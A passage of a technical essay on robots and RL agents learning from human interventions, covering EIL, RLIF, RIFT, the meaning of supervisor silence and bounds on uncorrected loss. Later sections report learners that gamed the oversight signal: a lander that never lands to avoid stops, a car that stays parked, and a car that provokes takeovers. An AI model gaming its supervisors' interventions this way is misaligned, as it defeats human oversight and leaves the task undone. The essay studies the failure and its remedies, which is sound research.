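The same theorem applies if the robot uses only the two threshold penalties, so in principle an emergency stop is enough. It also applies if the robot uses only the expert's actions during interventions, as the earlier method HG-DAgger does, but then it guarantees only that the robot copies the expert's recoveries well. In Spencer and colleagues' example, turning left at the start always leads to a state where the expert has to take over, and turning right never does. After taking over, the expert turns left. A robot trained only on interventions can copy this perfectly and still turn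 left at the start every time. Under EIL, the robot learns from the takeover that the initial left turn was bad, and from an uninterrupted run that the right turn was good.

### Early results from a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and in reality. At each step, the car chose among 64 short paths. Each path's score was a weighted sum of a constant and four features: whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to obstacles and how far it strayed from a reference route. The car trained separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, in runs of 50 to 70 steps. EIL treated the last 15 steps before each intervention, about three metres, as bad.

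They compared EIL with three other methods, which all started with the same very bad weights and one full demonstration:

- Behavioural cloning copies an expert who drives the whole time.
- DAgger lets the robot drive while the expert says what they would have done in every state.
- HG-DAgger learns only from the expert's actions during interventions.

In simulation, where a set of hand-tuned weights served as the expert, EIL had the lowest error in both settings, whether one counts the expert's samples or all samples. Of the five intervention thresholds tested, an intermediate one worked best, because a strict expert kept the car from encountering varied situations and a lenient one gave it too little feedback.

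The benefit was less clear with the real car and a human expert. The researchers counted the samples the car needed before it consistently took the right turn without a collision, and then measured the driving after 24 runs.

| Driver | Expert's samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
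| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger, which doesn't learn from uncorrected driving, learned to avoid collisions with half as many samples in total as EIL and 28 per cent fewer from the expert. It also kept slightly further from obstacles. But EIL's steering was 38 per cent less jerky, probably because HG-DAgger's data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that the expert had let pass.

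These are early results from one small car on one corner. The expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible, which makes silence easiest to interpret. In *Learning from Interventions*, an earlier version of the work, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues planned a user study of less consistent experts. The later paper tests the effect of inconsistency with a simulated expert in a racing game. This expert, a neural network, often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so its silence marked some bad states as good. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving.

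### Other reasons for silence

A supervisor who has looked away produces the same silence as one who approves. In the one-weight example, if the person is distracted when the learner wrongly abstains at R = −0.1, a learner that updates on silence infers that θ* is at most 0.2 and permanently excludes the true value of 0.28. If the same task returns and the person makes the correction, the learner must also infer that θ* is above 0.2, which leaves no candidates. This contradiction shows that one of the learner's assumptions was wrong. If the task never returns, the error may go undetected. The lapse would not have misled a learner that updates only after corrections.

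A wrong value for ε has similar effects. If the person tolerates losses of up to 0.1 but the learner believes the limit is 0.05, it will conclude from silence at R = −0.2 that θ* is at most 0.25, which is false. A learner that knows only a range for ε can avoid this error by using the highest value to interpret silence and the lowest to interpret corrections. With a range from 0.05 to 0.2, it would conclude from the silence at R = −0.2 and the correction at R = −0.1 that θ* is between 0.15 and 0.4. This interval is wider than before, but it contains the true value.

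The learner can also treat silence as probabilistic evidence. If a supervisor misses 30 per cent of errors above ε, and the learner thinks its choice is equally likely to be acceptable or not, one silence lowers the probability of an error from 50 to 23 per cent. Three silences about the same choice lower it to 3 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the supervisor's lapses are independent. If the supervisor can't see cyclists from where they are sitting, they will miss the same error every time, so repeated silences give the learner no more information than one.

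Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, criticise earlier methods for using silence without a model of why people stay silent. In their own model, a person intervenes with probability

Φ(gap − c)

The gap is the value of the action the person would take minus the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the gap equals c. So c acts as a tolerance without a sharp cutoff. With c = 1, the person stays silent 84 per cent of the time when the gap is 0 and 2 per cent of the time when it is 3.

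The gap depends on what the person expects the robot to do, because they have to decide whether to intervene before they see its action. They might intervene when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, even if it was about to stop. They might also stay silent because they wrongly expect it to stop, and their silence is then evidence that they trusted the robot, not that they approved of what it did. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore train a second network to predict what the person expects. After 15 episodes in each of four simulated tasks, their method matched or beat five alternatives. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to the same model that the learner assumed, so this comparison can't show how well the model describes people.

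The lack of a correction at a single moment is also weak evidence about the action taken then. Pronovost and colleagues assume in their theory that an intervention depends only on the current state and action, but their experiments also include supervisors with a reaction delay. Teegavarapu and colleagues observed people waiting to intervene until progress had stalled, in which case a bad action may go uncorrected when it happens. EIL partly allows for delays by treating the steps just before an intervention as bad, but this doesn't help if the intervention never comes.

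### When silence means disapproval

The correction protocol assumes that the person corrects bad choices and says nothing about acceptable ones. Many people do the opposite when they can also give praise. For example, a dog trainer who rewards good behaviour with treats and rarely punishes bad behaviour uses silence to mean "wrong".

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people teach a simple task to an animated dog. Every two seconds a rat approached from an edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards the correct edge. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

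| Strategy | Responds mostly to | Meaning of silence | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | both | little or nothing | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | correct actions | probably wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | wrong actions | probably correct | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | neither | little or nothing | 3 | 10 |

(The figures for paid workers combine three studies, in which the learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.)

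Only the punishment-focused trainers behaved like the supervisor in the correction protocol, and they account for less than 3 per cent of the volunteers' sessions and less than 1 per cent of the workers'. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, which probably explains why so many of them focused on rewards. The result doesn't carry over directly to a supervisor who has only a stop button, because that supervisor can't give praise. But it would be risky to assume that silence means approval in a system with both a stop button and a praise button.

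Loftin and colleagues use a probability model to work out what silence means under each strategy. Consider a trainer who gives no response to 10 per cent of the actions they judge correct and 90 per cent of those they judge wrong, and who misjudges 8.5 per cent of actions, the researchers' average estimate for volunteers. This trainer stays silent after 17 per cent of correct actions and 83 per cent of wrong ones, so silence is about five times as likely after a wrong action. A learner that assumed the trainer was punishment-focused would mistakenly treat each silence as a sign that the action was correct.

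One of their algorithms infers the trainer's strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, the algorithm can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or wrong actions in those situations, and use this to interpret silence in the others. In a study with volunteers, it learned the complete task in significantly fewer steps than a version that assumed a balanced strategy. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the task right, because the algorithm first needs enough explicit feedback to learn what silence means.

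The meaning of silence can also change during training. In one of the volunteer studies, trainers switched from a reward-focused to a balanced strategy in 7 per cent of sessions, perhaps because they began to single out errors once the dog was mostly right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a sensible strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising actions that the learner has adopted. Under that strategy, silence after a new action suggests that the action was wrong, while silence after a familiar one may only mean that the trainer no longer thinks it needs praise.

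Designers can partly settle what silence means by telling trainers in advance how the learner will interpret it. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the learner would take silence as positive and others that it would take silence as negative. The instructions changed how the trainers used silence, and the learner performed well only if its interpretation matched the instructions. Instructions don't help when the trainer isn't paying attention, which the survey treats as a separate problem that needs its own methods.

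## How much can be lost while every single error stays within the tolerance?

If a perfectly attentive supervisor never objects, we know only that each error they judged was within ε. Small losses can still add up over the steps of one task and over a long series of tasks.

### Small errors within one task

In the example of the narrow alley, a supervisor who judged single actions was stricter than one who judged whole policies, because the error was serious but rare. For minor errors that the machine keeps repeating, the reverse is true. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the two supervisors respond as follows:

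| Error | Loss from each action | How often | Loss of the whole policy | Judging actions | Judging policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the alley | 0.5 | one journey in 50, at step 20 | 0.001 | objects | silent |
| Dawdling | 0.05 | every step | 0.5 | silent | objects |

To work out how repeated errors add up, write g(s) for the loss from the machine's action in state s:

g(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

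V(s) is the value of the machine's own policy. Its total loss from the starting state s₀ splits into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = g(s₀) + [Q*(s₀, π(s₀)) − V(s₀)]

Both terms in the bracket begin with the same action, so they have the same chances of reaching each next state and collecting its reward. They differ only from s₁ onwards, where the best policy takes over in one case and the machine carries on in the other. The bracket therefore equals γ · E[V*(s₁) − V(s₁)], which is the original quantity one step later, multiplied by γ. Splitting it again and again gives

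V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the machine itself reaches.

This is the performance-difference identity. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves it the same way. Researchers usually credit it to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960).

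If no action loses more than ε, the sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the policy loses at most

ε / (1−γ)

This holds whether or not values include the factor 1−γ, since the factor would multiply both sides. In a task with H steps and no discounting, the loss is at most εH.

A world with a single state shows that the limit is exact. One action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and γ = 0.99. If we leave out the factor 1−γ, always choosing the better action is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Choosing the worse action once and the better one from then on is worth 99. Each time the supervisor judges the worse action, they therefore count a loss of only 1, and with a tolerance of 1 they never correct it. A machine that always chooses the worse action loses all 100 units.

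Losses from procrastination can build up in the same way. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 100 for doing a job. Postponing the job by one step is valued at 99, on the assumption that the machine will do it at the next step. A supervisor with a tolerance of 1 accepts every postponement, so the machine never does the job.

The rule for single actions catches irreversible errors, because the loss from each one includes all the future reward it destroys. It misses damage that the machine could still repair but never does.

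Amin and colleagues overlook a factor of 1/(1−γ) in a remark that links their two criteria. They describe the rule for actions as a noisy version of the rule for policies, because they take the average of V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)) over the policy's occupancy to be the policy's loss. The average has to be divided by 1−γ, and the occupancy has to include the starting state, which their definition leaves out. In the single-state example, each action loses 0.01 on their scale, so the average is 0.01, but the policy loses 1. The slip doesn't affect their mistake bounds, which don't rely on this remark. But a supervisor who judges actions and wants to keep the policy's loss below 0.1 would have to set the tolerance for each action at 0.001 when γ = 0.99.

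Another remedy is to add up recent shortfalls before deciding whether to intervene. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an automatic supervisor that compares a robot arm's progress at each step with an expected rate and adds up the recent shortfalls, giving older ones less weight. It takes over when the total, adjusted for how much of the task remains, gets too high. A robot that kept delaying its task would soon trigger a takeover. Judging single steps can also cause needless interventions, since a robot often passes through unpromising moments while adjusting its grip.

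In a test on two tasks with 20 episodes each, removing this accumulation lowered the success rate from 95 to 85 per cent. That is a difference of about four episodes, so it is weak evidence.

### Small errors across many tasks

Judging whole policies prevents losses from building up within a task, but not from one task to the next. If each of T uncorrected tasks loses up to ε, the total loss can reach εT, and losses can't cancel out because they are never negative. A mistake bound doesn't limit this total, because it counts only the tasks in which the person objects.

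The car that passed cyclists too closely on quiet roads lost 0.08 units per drive, so after a thousand such drives it has lost 80 units without being corrected. With ten weights between −1 and 1, the October algorithm keeps the total loss from all corrected errors below 127.5. Uncorrected losses of 0.1 per task add up to that amount after 1,275 tasks, and the total keeps growing.

A better algorithm can't prevent this. Suppose that a weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that every task offers a choice between nothing and ε units of that feature, where ε is the tolerance. The wrong choice loses exactly ε, so the person never objects and the learner gets no evidence about the weight. Whatever the learner does, it loses an average of ε/2 per task. With a tolerance of 0.1, the expected loss over a thousand tasks is 50.

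Methods that narrow a candidate set by cutting it have a similar weakness even when every choice is observed. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that researchers traditionally designed these methods to find one cut close to the hidden point as quickly as possible. Later cuts may still be far from that point, so a method that finds a close cut quickly can still have a large total loss.

If the learner sees the person's choice in every task, its total loss can stay finite forever, as the October algorithm showed. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, extends that result to people whose own choices are imperfect. If their choices fall short of the best options by D in total, the learner falls short of their choices by at most the order of

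√d + d^(1/4) · √D

when θ* has length at most 1. Suppose the person's choice is 0.1 below the best in every task. D then grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but √D only doubles when that number quadruples, so the learner's average shortfall relative to the person falls towards zero. A learner that sees only corrections may remain ε worse than the person forever.

### A student that can surpass its teacher

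So far, the supervisor has compared the machine with the best policy, which a real supervisor may not know. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use the supervisor's own policy as the standard. Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, has a fixed teacher and a student that learns by reinforcement learning. Both propose an action at every step, and the teacher takes over if

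V_T(s) − Q_T(s, student's action) > ε

V_T(s) is the value of letting the teacher act from state s onwards. Q_T is the value of taking the student's action now and then letting the teacher continue. If the student chooses at random among several actions, the rule uses the average of their Q_T values.

Theorem 3.4 guarantees that the student and teacher together earn at least

(the teacher's return) − ε/(1−γ)

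The proof uses the performance-difference identity, with the teacher in place of the best policy. The loss relative to the teacher is zero at steps where the teacher acts and at most ε at steps where the student acts, since the teacher would have taken over if the student's loss were larger. The discounted sum of these losses is therefore at most ε/(1−γ).

The theorem in the main text multiplies this allowance by 1−β, where β is a rate of intervention weighted by how much the two policies differ. The proof supports this factor only if β is instead the share of discounted time in which the teacher is in control. The safe version of the theorem is the one in the appendix, which omits the factor.

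The tolerance that lets small losses accumulate also lets the student try actions that may be better than the teacher's, so the theorem sets no upper limit on the pair's return. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a cautious teacher stuck behind a slow car and a student who wants to overtake. Under a rule that intervenes whenever the student's action differs too much from the teacher's, the teacher takes over every time and the pair never overtakes. Under the rule based on value, the student may pull out as long as the loss is at most ε by the teacher's estimate. That estimate assumes that the cautious teacher will drive from then on, so the tolerance has to cover any small apparent loss from starting to overtake.

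Xue and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the pair's return, relative to the teacher's, under the rule based on differing actions. But the gap these bounds allow grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, no policy's return can exceed 100 at that γ, so the upper bound is usually too high to matter. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence that the rule holds students back.

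The guarantee covers the pair, and a student driving alone may do much worse. Its return can differ from the pair's by at most β/(1−γ)² times the largest reward times the average difference between the two policies. With β at 5 per cent, γ at 0.99, an average difference of 0.2 and rewards of at most 1, that limit is 100. The largest possible return is also 100, so the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it.

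The safety guarantee has a similar gap. Xue and colleagues extend the theorem to crashes by subtracting a penalty η from the reward for each crash. The resulting limit on the pair's crashes rises by 1/η for every unit of reward the pair earns beyond the teacher's return. If η is 10 and the pair earns 50 units more than the teacher, the limit allows five crashes beyond those the tolerance permits.

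### Early results in a driving simulator

Xue and colleagues tested the method mainly in a driving simulator, with 100 training scenes, 50 new test scenes and four runs of each algorithm. The teachers were a good, a mediocre and a poor version of a driving program, saved at different stages of its training. The student reached a similar level of performance with each teacher within 200,000 steps, and it surpassed the weaker ones. Two earlier methods stayed close to the level of the mediocre and poor teachers and had more crashes and lane departures during training. One of them intervenes when the student's action differs from the teacher's, and Xue and colleagues' own method also performed poorly when they gave it a rule of that kind.

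The rule based on differing actions did best in one simpler test, balancing a pendulum, where each action is a single number and a slight adjustment to the teacher's choice is enough.

The researchers set the thresholds so that the teacher controlled less than 5 per cent of the steps. The tolerance was 1.2 and γ was 0.99, so the theorem allowed a loss of 120 units, six times the bonus for reaching the destination. The guarantee therefore explains little of the good driving, which came mostly from the student's own learning. The student also observed its rewards directly, so these results support the takeover rule but do not show that anyone's values can be learned from it.

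### Choosing the tolerance

A very strict supervisor can stop a student from learning good behaviour. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, study a supervisor that hands control to a backup policy when the student's action looks too much riskier than the backup's. Apart from errors in training, the student falls at most 2P/(1−γ) short of any better policy it might have learned, where P is the probability that the supervisor would have overridden that policy at some point. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the student loses at most 2 units out of 100 if P is 1 per cent, but could lose up to 40 if P is 20 per cent.

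Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, look for the best tolerance for a student that copies an expert. The expert takes over when the student's action is worse by more than ε, and the student trains only on those moments. In a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the student alone then loses at most

εH + δeH²

Here δ is the share of steps in which the expert takes over, and e is how often the student still fails to copy the expert in those situations. The first term comes from errors that the expert ignores and the second from imperfect copying. Take a task of 100 steps and an e of 1 per cent:

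- If the expert drives the whole time, the limit is 100, which is no guarantee at all.
- If a tolerance of 0.1 reduces the expert's share to 10 per cent, the limit is 10 + 10 = 20.
- If a tolerance of 0.5 reduces it to 2 per cent, the limit is 50 + 2 = 52.

Liu and colleagues recommend making the two terms equal and recalculating the tolerance during training. In their driving simulations, the tolerance fell as the student improved. Their method beat the alternatives in the simulator and in five of six Atari games when the experts were trained programs. It also did best when the expert was a human driver, though every method performed worse than it had with trained programs.

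In the correction protocol, the learner doesn't need a tolerant supervisor to improve, so the choice is simpler. A smaller tolerance means more corrections and less uncorrected loss, but the two change at very different rates. For ten weights and the centre-of-gravity learner, the worst cases are:

| Tolerance (ε) | Limit on corrections | Uncorrected loss allowed over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 100 |
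| 0.01 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 180 | 1 |

Each tenfold reduction adds about 50 corrections and removes nine tenths of the loss that can go uncorrected. If a correction costs the person c units, including the loss that provoked it, the sum of the two worst cases is lowest at

ε ≈ 2.18 · d · c / T

With ten weights, a thousand tasks and each correction counted as one unit of loss (c = 1), the best tolerance is about 0.022. The person then makes at most 113 corrections and loses at most 22 units to errors too small to correct, for a total of at most 135. A tolerance of 0.1 or 0.001 would raise that limit to about 180. If the machine will do ten times as many tasks, the best tolerance is one tenth as large, provided that the person can recognise such small losses.

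When the person corrects single actions by demonstrating single runs, the limit on corrections grows much faster as the tolerance ε shrinks, in proportion to 1/ε². The same calculation then gives a tolerance that shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so a thousand times as many tasks would justify a tolerance one-tenth as large.

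## Does a machine that learns to avoid interventions learn the task?

Choosing a tolerance carefully is worthwhile only if the machine learns the right lesson from interventions. The simplest lesson is that interventions are bad and should be avoided. A machine can learn this without seeing a task reward or assuming that the supervisor acts well. Whether it also learns the task depends on how many ways it can find to avoid interventions without doing the task.

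### Interventions as the only reward

The best case that a machine that learns to avoid interventions also learns the task comes from RLIF, which Luo and colleagues published in 2023. The machine acts, and the supervisor may take over for a few steps before handing control back. RLIF gives the step just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total discounted reward. A policy that never provokes an intervention scores 0, the highest possible total. Because the penalty also lowers the discounted totals of earlier steps, the machine can learn to avoid the situations that lead to interventions as well as the last action before one.

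In a small test on a 6 × 6 grid, the simulated supervisor wanted the machine to follow a particular route from one corner to the opposite one. The machine followed this route after 20 rounds of five runs each. Its estimated values for the squares still differed from the true ones, so it had learned how to act without identifying θ*.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on the machine's loss. Besides the machine's policy, their Theorem 6.3 involves the supervisor's own policy and a reference policy, which supplies the value function that the supervisor uses to judge actions. A machine that avoids interventions as far as possible loses at most

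min(L_ref, L_sup) + εm/(1−γ)

compared with the best policy.

- L_ref and L_sup are the losses of the reference policy and the supervisor's policy. Only the smaller one counts, so a clumsy supervisor with good judgement doesn't weaken the limit.
- ε is the tolerance for a single action, which the paper writes as δ.
- m is the share of discounted time in which the machine's action differs from the reference policy's or from the supervisor's, whichever is larger. It is at most 1.
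- 1/(1−γ) adds up the tolerated losses over all future steps.

Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with γ = 0.99. The supervisor's policy and the reference policy both pick the better action 90 per cent of the time, so each loses 10 of a possible 100 units. If the machine picks it 80 per cent of the time, it does worse than they do by an average of 0.1 per step. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.1 never objects, and the machine loses 20 units. Half of that loss comes from the imperfect reference and half from the tolerance, exactly as the formula allows.

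The theorem assumes a stricter supervisor than the one in the paper's experiments. In the proof, the supervisor has one policy for acting and one for judging, and steps in if the machine's action falls more than ε short of either policy's action. The supervisor's own actions must also pass this test, so they must be nearly as good as the judging policy's. In the experiments, the simulated supervisor compares the machine's action only with what they would have done. A machine that copied a clumsy supervisor exactly would meet that standard, so avoiding interventions gives it no incentive to do better.

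Luo and colleagues also conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because DAgger's upper limit on loss contains L_sup instead of the minimum. But a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Their limit for DAgger also describes a policy that avoids interventions, whereas DAgger copies the expert's actions.

### What RLIF achieved in 2023

The main experiments used a simulated robotic hand that turns a pen and two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. Luo and colleagues varied the supervisor's skill and compared interventions based on value with interventions at random moments. They also tested HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions during interventions. The pen scores are success rates, and the others are percentages of a reference expert's score.

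| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak supervisors, RLIF did far better than both the supervisor and HG-DAgger. An imitation method beat RLIF in only one of the nine combinations of task and supervisor skill. HG-DAgger scored 113 with the best supervisor on the walking task, using very frequent random interventions.

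The timing of interventions carried information, since random timing lowered the score in every row. But the hopping robot still scored 75 when a weak supervisor intervened at random, which gives no information about which actions are bad. It must have learned from something else, probably the 50 expert demonstrations in its initial data. Every step of those demonstrations had a reward of 0, and penalties appeared only in later runs, so training favored behaving as in the demonstrations. Simply imitating the initial data gave a score of 65.

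RLIF also needs a supervisor who judges well. In the walking task, with a supervisor at the 20 per cent level, RLIF scored 103 with a value function from a very good policy, 67 with one from a mediocre policy and 34 with one from a poor policy.

Luo and colleagues then had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. The arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. For both tasks, training started from five imperfect demonstrations. The operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be performing poorly, and each run lasted at most five seconds, so a robot that just waited would probably still have triggered an intervention.

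### The lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues (2026) give an example of a machine that learned to avoid interventions but not to do the task. In the simulation Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to use its engines to land on a pad. Their simulated supervisor stops the run if the craft is near the ground and descending too fast. It can avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. The craft that learned with RLIF stayed away and never landed. Repeated training runs produced quite different flights, but all of them avoided interventions.

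A similar failure had already occurred with a human supervisor. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car while a person sat at a steering wheel, ready to take over. When each takeover carried a constant penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point and never reached a destination. With a penalty that grew with the difference between the car's action and the person's, it succeeded in 83 per cent of tests. Without any penalty, it learned to make the person take over by driving straight at the edge of the road.

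The parked car is weaker evidence than the lander because the car also learned from the person's actions and the researchers ran the test only once. They attribute the result to late interventions, which can penalise the car for an action that was already correcting the problem.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested RLIF on a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet. People decided when to intervene, and an expert program supplied the corrective actions. For the first 3,000 training steps, RLIF did about as well as a second version that was also rewarded for success and penalized for safety violations. Then RLIF's performance fell rapidly, because it was mainly learning to avoid interventions. The researchers used the second version in their main comparisons because they thought the original would not be a fair competitor.

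### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Pronovost and colleagues explain such failures with a three-step geometric argument. They describe each policy by its occupancy, counted here for each state-action pair.

1. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. No share can be negative, and the time spent in each state has to match the time that flows into it from the starting states and from other states. These conditions are all linear, and linear conditions cut out a solid with flat sides. (This requires that policies may choose their actions at random.)
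2. The intervention rate is a linear function of the occupancy. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action a in state s, the rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its φ.
3. A linear function on such a solid takes its lowest value at a corner, along an edge or on a whole side. In the same way, a block on a table can touch it at a point, along a line or on a flat surface. Mathematicians call all of these faces.

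The policies that minimise interventions therefore form one face of the solid. The face is a single corner if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best policy. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, the face is large and contains many policies that are useless for the task.

Suppose a machine always faces the same three actions, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. Its possible occupancies form a triangle with one action at each corner. Compared with A, choosing B once loses 0.6 and choosing C once loses 1.

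| Tolerance (ε) | Actions that draw an intervention | Policies that avoid interventions | Largest difference in reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B and C | always A (a corner) | 0 |
| 0.7 | C | any mixture of A and B (an edge) | 0.6 |
| 1 | none | any mixture (the whole triangle) | 1 |

The last column gives Pronovost and colleagues' measure of informativeness, which is the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. A small number means that the interventions are informative. If it is at most 0.1, every policy that avoids interventions is within 0.1 of the best one on the face. If the face contains more than one occupancy, no method of choosing among them is right for every possible reward function.

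A larger tolerance can only enlarge the set of policies that avoid interventions, because every policy that satisfies a strict supervisor also satisfies a more lenient one, and some satisfy only the lenient one. Luo and colleagues prove this in their appendix, although their lemma describes the set's size as decreasing.

RLIF has no good way to choose among policies that avoid interventions. If some policy avoids them entirely, then removing every action that draws an intervention, or that could lead to a state where one is unavoidable, leaves a smaller decision problem in which RLIF's reward is 0 everywhere. The learning algorithm gives a bonus for acting unpredictably, which helps it explore. As that bonus becomes small, RLIF approaches the most random policy that avoids interventions. For the lander, landing and flying around above the pad both earn a reward of 0.

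### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It requires an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for example because it learned from demonstrations. At each step, the new policy π receives

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

The first term penalises interventions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the earlier policy's. The weight ω sets how much it matters to stay close to the earlier policy.

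When ω is very small, RIFT first avoids interventions and then chooses the policy on the face that is closest to π₀. In the smaller decision problem, this amounts to giving each action a reward of log π₀(a | s), plus the usual bonus for randomness. An action that the earlier policy chose half the time gets a reward of −0.7, and one it chose 5 per cent of the time gets −3.0. If the earlier lander usually headed for the pad, the new one therefore gets a higher reward for doing the same.

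RIFT guarantees that the new policy causes no more interventions than the earlier one, and strictly fewer unless the earlier one already had the lowest possible rate. The proof compares the two policies' total penalties, each of which combines a penalty for interventions with a penalty for differing from the earlier policy. The new policy minimises the total, so its total can't be higher than the earlier policy's. The earlier policy's total is just its intervention penalty, because it doesn't differ from itself. The new policy's intervention penalty therefore can't be larger than the earlier policy's. RLIF has no such guarantee, because a large bonus for randomness can raise the intervention rate.

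Fewer interventions don't guarantee a better result on the task, but Pronovost and colleagues give a limit on the loss in true reward, which depends on how closely log π₀ matches the true reward. If the two differ by at most e for every remaining action, the new policy loses at most 2e plus the logarithm of the number of actions, per step. With three actions, the logarithm is 1.1, which is already more than the policy could lose per step if all rewards lie within a range of 1. The logarithm disappears if the comparison also counts the bonus for randomness. The evidence that RIFT does well on the task itself comes mainly from experiments.

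### How well RIFT worked

The experiments used Lunar Lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. In most of them, the supervisor was a simulated expert who stopped the run if an action was worse than the best one by more than ε. For the lander, ε was set to 5, 3 and 1. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse with lenient ones, while RIFT consistently improved on the earlier policy. RIFT's advantage was largest when interventions were uninformative and the earlier policy was good. In one Half Cheetah example, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

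RIFT also performed much better when the supervisor reacted late. The table gives the lander's success rates when each stop came a fixed number of steps after the error.

| Delay in steps | RLIF (%) | RIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 99 |
| 8 | 27 | 100 |
| 20 | 35 | 99 |
| 32 | 1 | 99 |
| 64 | 2 | 99 |

A late stop penalises the wrong action, so the interventions become less informative. RLIF learns only from interventions, whereas RIFT can also rely on the earlier policy. RIFT was also robust to missed errors, succeeding 95 per cent of the time when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for RLIF. Unwarranted stops did more damage because they end the run and hide what would have followed. When even a good landing had a 99 per cent chance of an unwarranted stop, RIFT succeeded 61 per cent of the time, about the same as RLIF.

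A learner can also go wrong by treating a stop as the end of the task. It then counts all later rewards as lost, and this loss outweighs its other goals. In one test, the researchers set the intervention penalty to zero, so the learner should have kept the earlier policy. It still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore treats a stop as an interruption and estimates the value of what would have come next.

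RIFT landed the craft when the supervisor objected only to fast descents near the ground. A supervisor who considered only horizontal movement was less helpful, and some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, which that rule did not prevent. In another test, the rule against fast descents was so strict that it ruled out even the expert's normal landing. Under that rule, RIFT approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither of them had done.

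The theory also predicts when RIFT will fail. If the earlier policy chooses every action with equal probability, staying close to it means acting randomly, and RIFT reduces to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues constructed a less obvious case by training the earlier policy from scratch on interventions alone. This policy landed successfully nearly half the time, but it contained no information about the task beyond the interventions. As predicted, RIFT hardly changed its success rate.

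No people took part in these comparisons, so the results don't show how RIFT would perform with human supervisors. And the supervisor could only stop the run, so RLIF didn't receive the recovery actions that Luo and colleagues' supervisors provided.

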